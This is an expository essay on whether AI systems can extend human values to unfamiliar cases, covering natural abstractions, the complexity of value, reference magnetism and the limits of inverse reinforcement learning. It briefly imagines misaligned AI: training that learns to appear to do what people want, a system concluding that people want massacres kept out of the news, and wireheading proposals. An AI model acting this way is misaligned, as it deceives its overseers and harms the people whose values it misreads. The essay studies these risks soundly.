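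A high raw score therefore doesn't show that training gave two networks the same concepts. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the architecture that language models share, and that training makes them less similar. They did not calibrate these scores, so width may have inflated them. But nearest-neighbour overlap, which width affects much less, was also higher for the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). The comparison may still depend on the layer, because the trained models reached a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers. The result also doesn't rule out that trained networks share learned concepts. Two untrained networks might score higher because both group problems by their wording, even if two trained ones agree on something more meaningful.

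Usama and Chang also found that models' representations were more similar in earlier layers than in later ones. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the representation whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Across middle layers, representations were more similar between models that gave different answers (0.951) than between models that gave the same answer (0.906), and more similar when both models were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897).

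These figures are also uncalibrated, and in mathematics the models were more alike on the problems that most of them solved. Even so, the figures are a reason to be cautious about treating agreement between networks as a sign that a concept is right. Two systems that represent a situation in nearly the same way can still act differently, or they can make the same mistake.

### Inputs unlike the training data

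Value extrapolation depends on inputs that are rare or absent in training. As with approximate natural latents, an average over mostly familiar inputs can hide complete disagreement about the rare ones. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because rare inputs make up the same small share of it.

The best evidence on rarity comes from *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026). Bangachev and colleagues measured how well language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors for search and comparison) agreed on common English words, and found better agreement on more frequent words. The pattern fitted a standard statistical rule in which the noise in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so a word that is a hundred times rarer would have ten times as much noise in its representation. They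 expect hardly any agreement on inputs far from anything in training, but they did not measure this.

According to Bangachev and colleagues, other researchers have already used such disagreement to build detectors for unfamiliar inputs. A system could ask a person before acting when several networks disagreed about a new case, but this would not catch mistakes that all the networks shared.

Bangachev and colleagues also propose a model of what networks have in common. In this model, each input has a small set of attributes, and a network's representation of the input is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus noise. An input's attributes are the same for all networks, while the weights and directions depend on the network and its training. As evidence, the researchers extracted sparse features from the representations of various models, with only a few features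 active for each input. These features usually matched across models better than the full representations did.

If this model is right, it explains why networks can have the same items as neighbours but different distances between them. It also suggests how networks' concepts could diverge in cases where features that usually occur together do not. Two networks might both represent a surgical patient as having a working brain but no heartbeat, yet weight these attributes differently, so that one classifies the patient as alive and the other as dead.

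### Value concepts

The experiments in this dispute compared networks on images, captions, videos, common words and test questions, none of which was designed to show whether networks share concepts such as fairness, consent or harm. Some related work transfers concepts between language models. Usama and Chang cite Huang and colleagues (2025) for evidence that a linear map between two models' representations can transfer an influence on behaviour from one model to the other. If this worked for a moral concept, it would show that the two models encode the concept compatibly on the examples used to fit and test the map.

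Even a perfect match between two networks' representations would not settle what the shared representation stands for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a system enters a certain state whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone does not settle whether the state stands for dogs, with the horse as an error, or for "dogs or badly lit horses". Similarly, if two networks trained on the happy videos had an identical state that was active for every video, their agreement would not settle whether the state stands for happy people or for videos of them.

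Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state, so researchers need to study what a representation does as well as what it resembles. For a concept like death, they would match the representation across several networks on ordinary cases, then test the networks on patients whose hearts have stopped but whose brains still work, comparing both representations and decisions. If networks with different designs and training data made the same decisions about these patients, that would be much better evidence of a shared concept than any score on familiar captions. Networks trained on the same human writing could also agree because they had copied the same human judgements, so the test would work best on cases people had not yet written about.

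## Whether human values are simple or natural

Even if capable learners share many concepts, this helps with value extrapolation only if human values are among those concepts or easy to build from them. Wentworth argued in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* that they may be, and that ordinary training could therefore give a system the right goals without any special method. His argument needs four premises:

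1. The things people value are natural abstractions.
2. A learner that is good at prediction already represents them.
3. Given that learner's world model, human values have a short description.
4. Training on examples of what people want will select that description.

Wentworth imagined training a network in two stages. The network first learns to predict a large body of unlabelled data, forming concepts as it does. Some networks, for example, represent "tree" by the activity of a single unit or a simple combination of a few. The network then learns from data about what people want. These data are only a rough guide to human values, but a network that already represents the values themselves can score well by using that representation.

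In 2020 he estimated a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that a broad class of such systems would contain a simple representation of human values. If they did, he thought training had only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of using it. A system might instead model the process that produced the labels, or learn to appear to do what people wanted. Overall, that comes to about 10 per cent, and he thought the chance of long-term success was perhaps half that. The possibility interested him because such a system would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, though nobody could be sure that it was.

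### What people value and how they rank it

Wentworth later said that the essay explained one distinction poorly. He thinks the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are probably natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. On this reading, the 70 per cent was the probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that the inputs are natural abstractions. He has since raised it to at least 85 per cent.

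If human values are built from natural concepts, that rules out values about gerrymandered objects but does little to settle how people trade one good against another. A logger, a conservationist and a satellite mapping system all need the concept of a forest, but people disagree about how much forest a new hospital is worth. If someone cares about ten natural things and rates the importance of each from 1 to 10, there are ten billion possible sets of priorities, all built from the same concepts.

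AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, similarly says that any specific conception of value, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but that it is plausible that some parts of human values are. It adds that a system that lacked a natural concept could learn it from little data, since people need little data to explain ideas to each other.

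A concept can also be natural in the weaker sense that anyone who encounters what it describes would soon need it. Most civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but they would have no reason to think of the exact shape of a human body unless they met humans. If human values are like the body's shape, a system trained on human writing will probably represent them, even though an alien physicist who had never met humans would not. This weaker sense may be enough for Wentworth's argument.

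Human values may lack the single clear outline that a body has. A person's preferences often conflict, and there are several reasonable ways to reconcile them and to combine them with other people's. Wentworth considers wide cultural differences the main kind of argument against values being natural. A natural latent over separate cultures could contain only what can be learned from each culture by itself, such as attachment to children, and would leave out everything on which they differ.

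Minds also combine natural concepts into complicated new ones. Animals evolved in a world of gases and seas, but none of them wants to compress gas. People evolved among predators and prey, yet they came to value luxury and romantic love, which would have been very hard to predict from the concepts that describe an ecosystem. A trained system could likewise end up valuing a strange mixture that people don't want, even if every ingredient is natural and human happiness is one of them.

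The comparison with evolution has two weaknesses. People take most of their values from the families and societies they grow up in, which already have the relevant concepts, and engineers control a network's data much more closely than evolution controlled our ancestors' experience. Even so, a mind can have a concept without making it a goal. People know about stars and nation states, but hardly anyone tries to maximise the number of either. The argument therefore still depends heavily on its fourth premise.

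### Values about things that may not exist

A system could predict human behaviour without a usable representation of human values. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, but their values would be scattered across the molecules with no simple way to pick them out. Wentworth replies that real systems can't run such simulations and have to rely on summaries. He concedes that researchers might still not recognise the summary that represents values, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object it would be.

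His essay *The Pointers Problem*, also from 2020, raises a more fundamental difficulty. People want others to be happy, not merely to look happy, so their values depend on latent variables in their own world models. It is unclear what a system should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Ghosts don't exist, so the system can't make them happy, and convincing the person that they are happy wouldn't fulfill a wish about the ghosts themselves.

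To see where the difficulty lies, let h stand for the variables in a person's world model and m for those in the machine's. If u is the person's value function, the machine needs a translation t from its own variables to the person's, and the value of an outcome is

$$u(t(m))$$

The concept of a tree has a good translation. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that the same pattern recurs all over the Earth and that examining one tree gives information about others. The concept of a ghost can't be translated this way because nothing in the world corresponds to it. The machine could use the person's own world model instead, but that model may be wrong or may not include what the machine can do, as a medieval farmer's didn't include genetic engineering.

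When familiar features stop occurring together, the problem is usually that a concept has too many possible translations. A nurse in 1850 might have had clear views about keeping patients alive, but a modern system could translate her "alive" as having either a beating heart or a working brain. Wentworth thinks the translation, rather than u, is the conceptually difficult part of specifying values. His later theorems on natural latents do not cover ghosts or stopped hearts, because one of the theorems' conditions fails in those cases.

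The wrong translation can also look right to the people who check it. In one of Wentworth's examples, a system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when its news photographs show mass graves, but they miss the killings in worlds without such photographs. The system infers from these rankings that people want massacres kept out of the news.

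### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values have no short description. *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he contributed to, presents the thesis in detail. According to the thesis, if a programmer had to write down goals for an AI that would get no further information about humans, those goals would need to contain a lot of data, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

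The entry cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The items don't seem to reduce to one another, and many would be hard to define on their own.

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about "worthwhile happiness". The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. The programmer objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each correction supplies a fact that the earlier ones did not imply.

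Arbital's general argument that no clever principle generates all these facts is that hardly any random string can be compressed. But values are not a random string. Evolution and culture produced them by processes with a lot of regularity, and Goldblum and colleagues found that labels in real data sets compress far better than random ones. Arbital also gives more specific evidence by citing failed attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, but admits that there is no general proof that every attempt must fail.

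If the thesis is right, values are harder to extrapolate than facts. Answering factual questions has a simple core, which Arbital identifies with Occam's razor and Bayesian updating. Our ancestors evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, and in the process they acquired enough of this core for their descendants to discover general relativity. Without a similar core for values, a system that judged many moral cases well could still fail on an unfamiliar one.

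Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that a nearly correct description of human values might not produce a nearly ideal result, which would make their complexity matter more. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of friendship or discovery but not care whether there was a friend or a discovery. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them.

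These cases show that some features of human values may be indispensable, but not how many. Suppose that only three of the 30 open choices in the earlier example are critical. If a learner has a 90 per cent chance of getting each choice right, it has a 4 per cent chance of getting all 30 right but a 73 per cent chance of getting the critical three right. The danger depends mostly on how many features are critical and whether the learner tends to miss those in particular.

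Readers of the essay also objected that the fragility of values depends on how they are conveyed. Someone who hears a 12-digit phone number once and writes it down from memory will probably make a mistake, but probably won't if they can write each digit as they hear it and ask for corrections. Yudkowsky's examples are therefore most worrying for a system that fixes its goals once and then becomes too powerful to correct.

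In the same discussion, one participant roughly estimated how likely other minds are to share certain human values. They thought an evolved alien species would very likely have something like pleasure and pain, because natural selection can easily find reinforcement learning. They gave human-style boredom a medium probability and a sense of humour a low one. These are guesses, but they fit the view that some parts of human values are natural and others are accidents of our history.

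### Deriving values from other values

Another reader compared human values to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scored positions using about 8,000 features. Someone who lost them all could work out an equally good set from the aim of winning at chess. If most human values served a few basic ends in this way, a short description of those ends would be enough. The reply was that a Deep Blue that loved its features for their own sake would not accept a replacement, even one that won more games.

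de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a more systematic version of the idea. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, so his behaviour contains no direct evidence that he would mind one. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have one either. People make such predictions easily because they know that others value their health and that scorpions threaten it.

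He proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. If she thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 10 to 4 per cent, its impact is (−4) − (−10), or 6. The impact would be zero for someone already immune.

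A learner that knows the basic values and the person's beliefs can apply this formula to events that have never happened. It can work out that people would dislike an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy many things they are known to care about. de Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex.

His argument greatly reduces the number of separate facts a learner needs, since a few basic values can imply attitudes to a vast number of events. But it doesn't show that the basic values themselves are few or simple. Arbital also anticipates the argument and replies that an apparent means may no longer serve its end when an agent has more options. A person who wants others to be happy may give them more freedom, because freedom usually helps. A much more powerful system could make them happier by stimulating their brains directly, and it would then have no reason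 to protect their freedom.

Ordinary behaviour may not show whether people value freedom for itself or for its effects, because freedom and its benefits usually go together. A learner that wrongly treats freedom as only a means may discard it. A learner can also mistake a means for an end. For example, if it values vaccination for itself, it may keep vaccinating people against a disease that no longer exists.

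False beliefs raise a similar question. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless but would quit if they knew it was harmful. He leaves open whether a system should serve what the smoker wants now or what they would want with accurate beliefs.

### Describing values to a learner that knows people

The complexity thesis applies to a system that cannot look at humans, and this leaves defenders of Wentworth's argument a good reply. A description can be much shorter when the reader already knows something. The conditional complexity of x given y is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has y as an input:

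$$K(x\mid y)=\min\{|p| : U(p,y)=x\}$$

The text of a long novel is complex, but "the third book from the left" describes it completely to someone standing in front of the right shelf. Likewise, if a world model contains a million concepts, a list of them needs only about 20 bits per entry (2^20 is about a million), even for concepts that would take thousands of bits to define from scratch.

Arbital accepts this possibility. Its thesis concerns goals written directly into the system, and it exempts "meta" solutions, in which the system learns its goals by studying people. It also allows that a very small program could pick out human values by repeatedly simulating evolution until a species like ours appeared. Arbital excludes that method because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard about a hundred billion intelligent species. So Yudkowsky can be right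 about how complex values are when described from scratch, and Wentworth about how complex they are when described to a learner that knows people.

Knowing people shortens the wrong descriptions as well, however. The lengths in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Candidate goal | Bits from scratch | Bits given a world model that contains people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one sensor's reading high | 100 | 20 |
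| What people want | 8,000 | 20 |
| What people say they want | 8,050 | 20 |
| What people spend money on | 7,950 | 20 |

If goals are described from scratch, a simplicity prior favours the sensor over human wants by a factor of 2^7900, which would be very hard for evidence to overcome. If they are described using the world model, the prior favours neither, and a few examples of people's choices can eliminate the sensor. This makes a goal close to human values a realistic possibility. But the prior doesn't distinguish what people want from what they say they want, and these agree in most examples.

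If a thousand of the million concepts fit the examples equally well, the right one needs a label about 10 bits shorter than each of the others to get half the probability. There is little reason to expect this, because a world model would normally give its shortest labels to the concepts it uses most often for prediction, and the most useful concept for prediction need not be the best goal. For example, what people say may be more useful for predicting text than what they want.

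The best goal may even have a longer description than similar goals. Many people would prefer a powerful system to follow what they would want if their beliefs were accurate, as in the case of the smoker. A description of this goal has to specify the correction to their beliefs as well as the concept of wanting. If the correction adds 10 bits, the prior favours the smoker's present wish by about a thousand to one. Wentworth's third premise could then be true even if the simplest description picked out the wrong version of human values.

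### Values that could continue in several ways

The history of concepts gives some evidence of how often one way of extending a concept is clearly simpler than the others. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that concepts in physics tend to extrapolate well because the older concept usually approximates something exact in the newer theory. For example, the concept of energy before relativity approximates the relativistic one. There is no known exact theory that values approximate. Armstrong notes that the judgements of every living person about every realistic, short situation contain only a finite amount of information, but he regards how easily those judgements extend to extreme situations as a question for experiments.

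Even a concept from physics, temperature, has split into a physical meaning and a felt one, and a system that has to keep a house warm would have to account for which one its owners care about. A drug that made people feel warm in a freezing room would satisfy the felt meaning but might kill them. A thermostat could hold the physical temperature steady while a feverish patient shivered. People want some combination of the two, so a prior that put nearly all its weight on either one would misrepresent what they value.

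Legal equality is a better example of how an untidy collection of attitudes can have a simple extension that many people accept. Armstrong describes people's innate feelings about fairness as depending so much on the situation that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem right or wrong on grounds of equality. Societies nevertheless came to accept that everyone is equal before the law, an idea that takes far less information to state than the feelings behind it.

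Legal equality need not be the only short extension of these feelings. Armstrong suspects that if people forgot about laws and built a new principle from the same feelings, the result might be quite different. Legal equality also permits a good deal of inequality and leaves out some of the original feelings. Its simplicity therefore gives some support to the claim that short extensions exist, but much less to the claim that learners would agree on one.

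Armstrong also mentions the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The extension people eventually accepted was simpler than the practice of 1776, because it removed exceptions from the rule. But a learner that studied how the people who wrote those words behaved would have found plenty of evidence for the exceptions. To reach the modern conclusion, it would have had to treat much of their behaviour as a mistake and their general statement as a better guide to their values. A preference for simplicity favours this interpretation only if the learner doesn't have too much data about what people did.

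Simplicity may favour the wrong account of liberty. Suppose engineers could create people who sincerely wanted to spend their lives serving others and who could leave but never wished to. On one account, people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want, so these servants are free, and creating more of them creates more free people. A second account adds that nobody may have designed people's wants for his own benefit. This condition makes the second account longer, but many who reject the servants' situation would consider the condition essential.

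People already object to brainwashing, so this condition is not an arbitrary exception. But that doesn't settle the servants' case, because a victim of brainwashing once had other wishes and the servants never did. All of us also have wants that come from genes and an upbringing we didn't choose. Thoughtful people could disagree about the servants even if they agreed about every person who has ever lived.

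It may be possible to avoid the choice in cases like this. Armstrong says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear line between humans and other animals, and some of the fiercest disputes are about embryos, where the line is less clear. Human rights would be much harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. He suggests that society could draw the boundary generously or decide not to create beings that would undermine the principle. The second policy would also work for engineered servants, but a system could follow it only if it recognised in advance which creations would force such a choice.

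### Whether moral words have privileged meanings

Lewis's theory of natural properties suggests another way to settle how human values extend to new situations. If "right" refers to a natural property, then the word has a correct application in those situations, whatever people say about them.

Philosophers have discussed this mainly through Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. People on Moral Twin Earth use the word "right" much as we do, to recommend actions and settle what to do. But suppose a different property guides their use of it, so that our judgements broadly follow the consequences of actions while theirs follow duties. Väyrynen (2018) explains in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that, according to a causal theory of reference, a term refers to whatever its use is causally linked to in the appropriate way. Their "right" would then seem to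 refer to something other than ours. If we called an act right and they denied it, both sides could be telling the truth, even though this looks like a real disagreement.

Colour words seem different from moral words. If another community applied "red" to shades that we call orange, we would say that they meant something slightly different by it. Dunaway and McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, hold that what central moral terms refer to is more stable than what many descriptive terms refer to. They argue that the best explanation is reference magnetism, Lewis's idea that a word tends to refer to the most natural property that fits its use well enough. Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, describes the proposal in terms of a moral "joint in nature", which could make two communities'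 moral words refer to the same thing even if they used them differently. One of the communities would then be wrong about some actions.

Such a property would greatly help value extrapolation, but reference magnetism is hard to reconcile with the complexity of value. A simple property, such as producing the most pleasure, is probably more natural than any property that covers everything on Frankena's list. If naturalness counts for a lot, "good" might refer to the simple property even though most people reject many of its consequences. If it counts for little, what "good" refers to depends mostly on how people use the word, and their usage doesn't settle how to extend human values to new situations.

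Moral words can also have stable meanings without natural divisions in the world to fix them. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) derives this stability from substantive assumptions about right and wrong, together with radical interpretation, which assigns people the thoughts that make the best sense of them. A machine could not use this account to discover human values from scratch, because it would need some of those assumptions before it could interpret anyone. Other philosophers deny that disagreement requires shared meaning, because two people can disagree about what to do even if they attach different properties to the word "right".

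Even if a word has a privileged meaning, that meaning might not settle what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, considers people who know both which acts are right and which acts are "right" in the twin community's sense. They would still have to decide which of the two to act on, and facts about what the words mean would not settle that. Likewise, people could learn that their word "liberty" had always referred to a property that the engineered servants have, accept this, and still object to a system that created such servants.

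## When the simplest explanation of behaviour gives the wrong values

A learner could study what people do instead of what moral words mean. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a person's reward function from their actions. But actions reflect mistakes as well as wants. People forget things, put off unpleasant tasks and misjudge odds, so a learner has to decide which actions show what a person wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot settle this, and prove part of their argument.

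### Planners and rewards

A policy, written π, specifies the action a person takes in every possible state. A reward function R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the policy if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works. The learner can predict what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would add nothing.

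Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For a given policy π, one such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose Nora refuses cigarettes every morning and smokes every evening. With two states (morning and evening) and two actions (refusing and smoking), there are four possible policies. If each combination of state and action can have a reward of 1 or −1, there are 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4^16 planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any reward function, a quarter of these planners produce Nora's behaviour. If all planners are equally likely, her behaviour therefore has the same probability under every reward function, and the learner finds out nothing about what she wants.

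A system that acts without knowing which reward function is right can do great harm. Its regret under a reward function is the gap between the total reward it earns and the most it could have earned. Changing R to −R turns the best policy into the worst, so a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the full gap between best and worst, which is the largest possible regret. Since R and −R both fit the observed behaviour, some reward function that fits it gives the system at least half the largest possible regret, whatever the system does. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

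### When the planner is known

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming a particular planner. That helps a great deal, but some ambiguity remains. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even if people always choose the best action, a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever they do, because it makes every action equally good.

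A more forgiving assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. Under this assumption, a reward of zero predicts random behaviour, so it no longer fits everyone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem on what remains uncertain. In a single environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to a shaping term:

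$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here Φ is any bounded function of the state, s′ is the next state, and β is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. The extra terms add an amount in one state and subtract it in the next, so over a whole plan everything cancels except Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. The two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour, and the learner can't distinguish them however much behavioural data it has.

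The cancellation depends on how actions lead from one state to another, so it can fail in a new environment. For the same reason, watching people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments if the training environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states. The learner doesn't have to identify the reward fully.

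Other researchers accept that they can't recover the exact reward and aim for something weaker. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that would make a player respond to an opponent approximately as the true reward would, but finds that even this can be impossible from a fixed pair of strategies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's beliefs as unknown too and asks which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given all the world models that fit its past behaviour.

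None of this removes the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann raise. In their setting the planner is unknown, and observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the learner already knows what the person would do in every environment.

### Five explanations of one smoker

A simplicity prior does not rule out degenerate accounts, such as a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that are very short but useless as accounts of what a person wants. They also show how to reverse any account without making it much longer. The possibilities for Nora are as follows, with the reward for abstaining first and the reward for smoking second.

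| Explanation | Planner | Morning rewards | Evening rewards | What a system maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora wants to quit but gives in when tired | Best action in the morning, worst in the evening | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Help her quit |
| The same pair negated | Worst action in the morning, best in the evening | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | Get her to smoke in the morning too |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Ignores the reward and follows her policy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
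| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | Action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Keep her habits exactly as they are |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever she does | Action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Reverse both habits |

All five pairs predict Nora's behaviour perfectly. The second row negates both the planner and the reward function, which can be done to any pair. The negative of a planner p treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore reverses the sign twice and gives back the original policy. For Nora, the negated pair implies that she wants to smoke all day and makes a mistake every morning.

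### Why the bad explanations are short

The argument about length has two steps. First, no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because anyone who has the pair can apply the planner to the reward and obtain the policy. If the instruction to do so takes a bits, then

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+a$$

Second, each degenerate pair takes only a little more description than the policy. For example, the indifferent pair needs the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a zero. If these additions take b bits, then

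$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+b\le K(p,R)+a+b$$

where p_π is the indifferent planner. This holds for every compatible pair (p, R), including the shortest. If a typical person's policy took ten million bits to describe and a and b were 50 bits each, the indifferent pair would be within 100 bits of the shortest pair there is.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one where turning any pair into a degenerate pair, or into its negation, adds at most c bits for some small c. Someone could rig a language so that this fails, since the invariance theorem puts no limit on the constant. But the operations involved are very basic, such as finding the action with the highest reward, which takes one short loop in most programming languages.

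Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours a reward of zero, which is as simple as a reward can be. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could then combine these pairs, using the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in others.

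A prior that also penalises computing time does no better. The indifferent planner does not use its reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower if it has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can take a shortcut if it can inspect the program that calculates the reward.

### A value and its opposite

Negation causes the most trouble for a system that has to act. If the prior gives a planner-reward pair and its negation the same weight, then R and −R are equally probable whatever the behaviour was, because for each planner that fits the behaviour with R, the negated planner fits it with −R. The two rewards then cancel, as with Filan's bank balance at even odds, and every course of action has an expected value of zero.

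If Nora's system had concentrated its probability on the first two rows of the table, its effective number of candidates would be only two, but it would still have no reason to prefer helping her quit to handing her a cigarette at breakfast.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove only that the lengths differ by at most c bits, but a small difference is worse than none. If the negated pair were one bit shorter, it would have two thirds of the weight, and a system that maximised expected reward would pursue −R as if −R were certain to be correct. Ordinary programming languages offer no principled way to choose between the pairs, because a program that stores costs and minimises them is about as long as one that stores rewards and maximises them, and engineers use both.

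### What the proof leaves open

In reasonable languages, the degenerate pairs are provably within c bits of the shortest compatible pair, and the negation of any pair is provably within c bits of the original. But c may be large enough to matter. If the pair that people would endorse were the shortest and each degenerate pair were 10 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour the endorsed pair over each degenerate one by 1,024 to one.

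Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further conjecture, that the endorsed pair is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. One of their three arguments for it is that an endorsed pair contains detailed information about human error. In one experiment they cite, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An endorsed pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake, while the degenerate pairs include only trivial information about mistakes, such as that nobody ever makes them.

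The paper's second argument is that the line between wants and mistakes depends on who draws it. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in some well-known gambles, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A particular pair has to include a choice on each such point, and the policy doesn't determine which choice to make. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour, without success.

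These arguments are suggestive but incomplete, because even if the endorsed pair is complex, human behaviour is complex too. If people do act by applying a flawed planner to a fixed set of wants, then describing the wants and the flaws might be the shortest way to describe what they do. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they contain a description of the behaviour plus something extra. Past failure is also weak evidence. Physicists haven't found a final theory either, but few people conclude that the true laws must be more complicated than a list of events.

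The comparison with physics also suggests that the argument might prove too much, since one could split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. But a physicist who only wants to predict events loses nothing by using an odd split, whereas a system that adopts a person's reward and discards their planner depends entirely on where the split falls. It is also far from clear that a brain contains a separate reward at all. The shortest account of Nora's evenings may describe nicotine, habit and fatigue without labelling any of them a want or a mistake, in which case someone would have to add the labels.

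The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved. Even if it is false, the negated pair remains about as simple as the endorsed one.

### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as acting sensibly, and that observation alone cannot supply these normative assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be. People manage to judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

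If we make the weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want across most of their lives, an account on which Nora fails at nearly everything she tries becomes very improbable. This is enough to reject most negated pairs, but it doesn't settle the case of her smoking, where she succeeds half the time on either account. It also doesn't exclude the greedy pair, on which she always gets exactly what she wants.

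Noisy rationality is a stronger assumption, and it can lead a learner to infer the wrong values. In its usual form, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^Δ, where Δ is the first action's value minus the second's. Suppose Nora smokes on 28 evenings out of 30. The odds are 14 to one, so the learner infers that Δ is about 2.6 in favour of smoking. Noise can explain an occasional lapse, but the learner will take a regular one as a preference. More evenings like these will make it more confident that Nora prefers to smoke, even if she regrets every cigarette.

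Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data. Some methods model specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer the biases and preferences together. Another method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. A learner can also look for biases in tasks where the reward is known. If a smoker gambles impulsively in the evening in a game played for money, their smoking may be impulsive too.

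These methods are an improvement because a few assumptions let the data determine the rest. But the game is informative only if Nora wanted to win money and the same weakness affects both choices, and someone has to supply both assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann regard finding a minimal set of such assumptions as the best way forward, and they warn that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

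### Evidence beyond behaviour

We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. Each explanation fits the call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

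We could tell whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win by looking at how she reasons. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. The theorem covers only the policy, so it doesn't rule out evidence about her reasoning.

To use it, though, a researcher has to know which signal in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning. Neurons don't have names that suggest their meaning, as variables in a written program do. Watching Alice play other games would help in practice, but this would bring back assumptions about how her wants connect with her actions.

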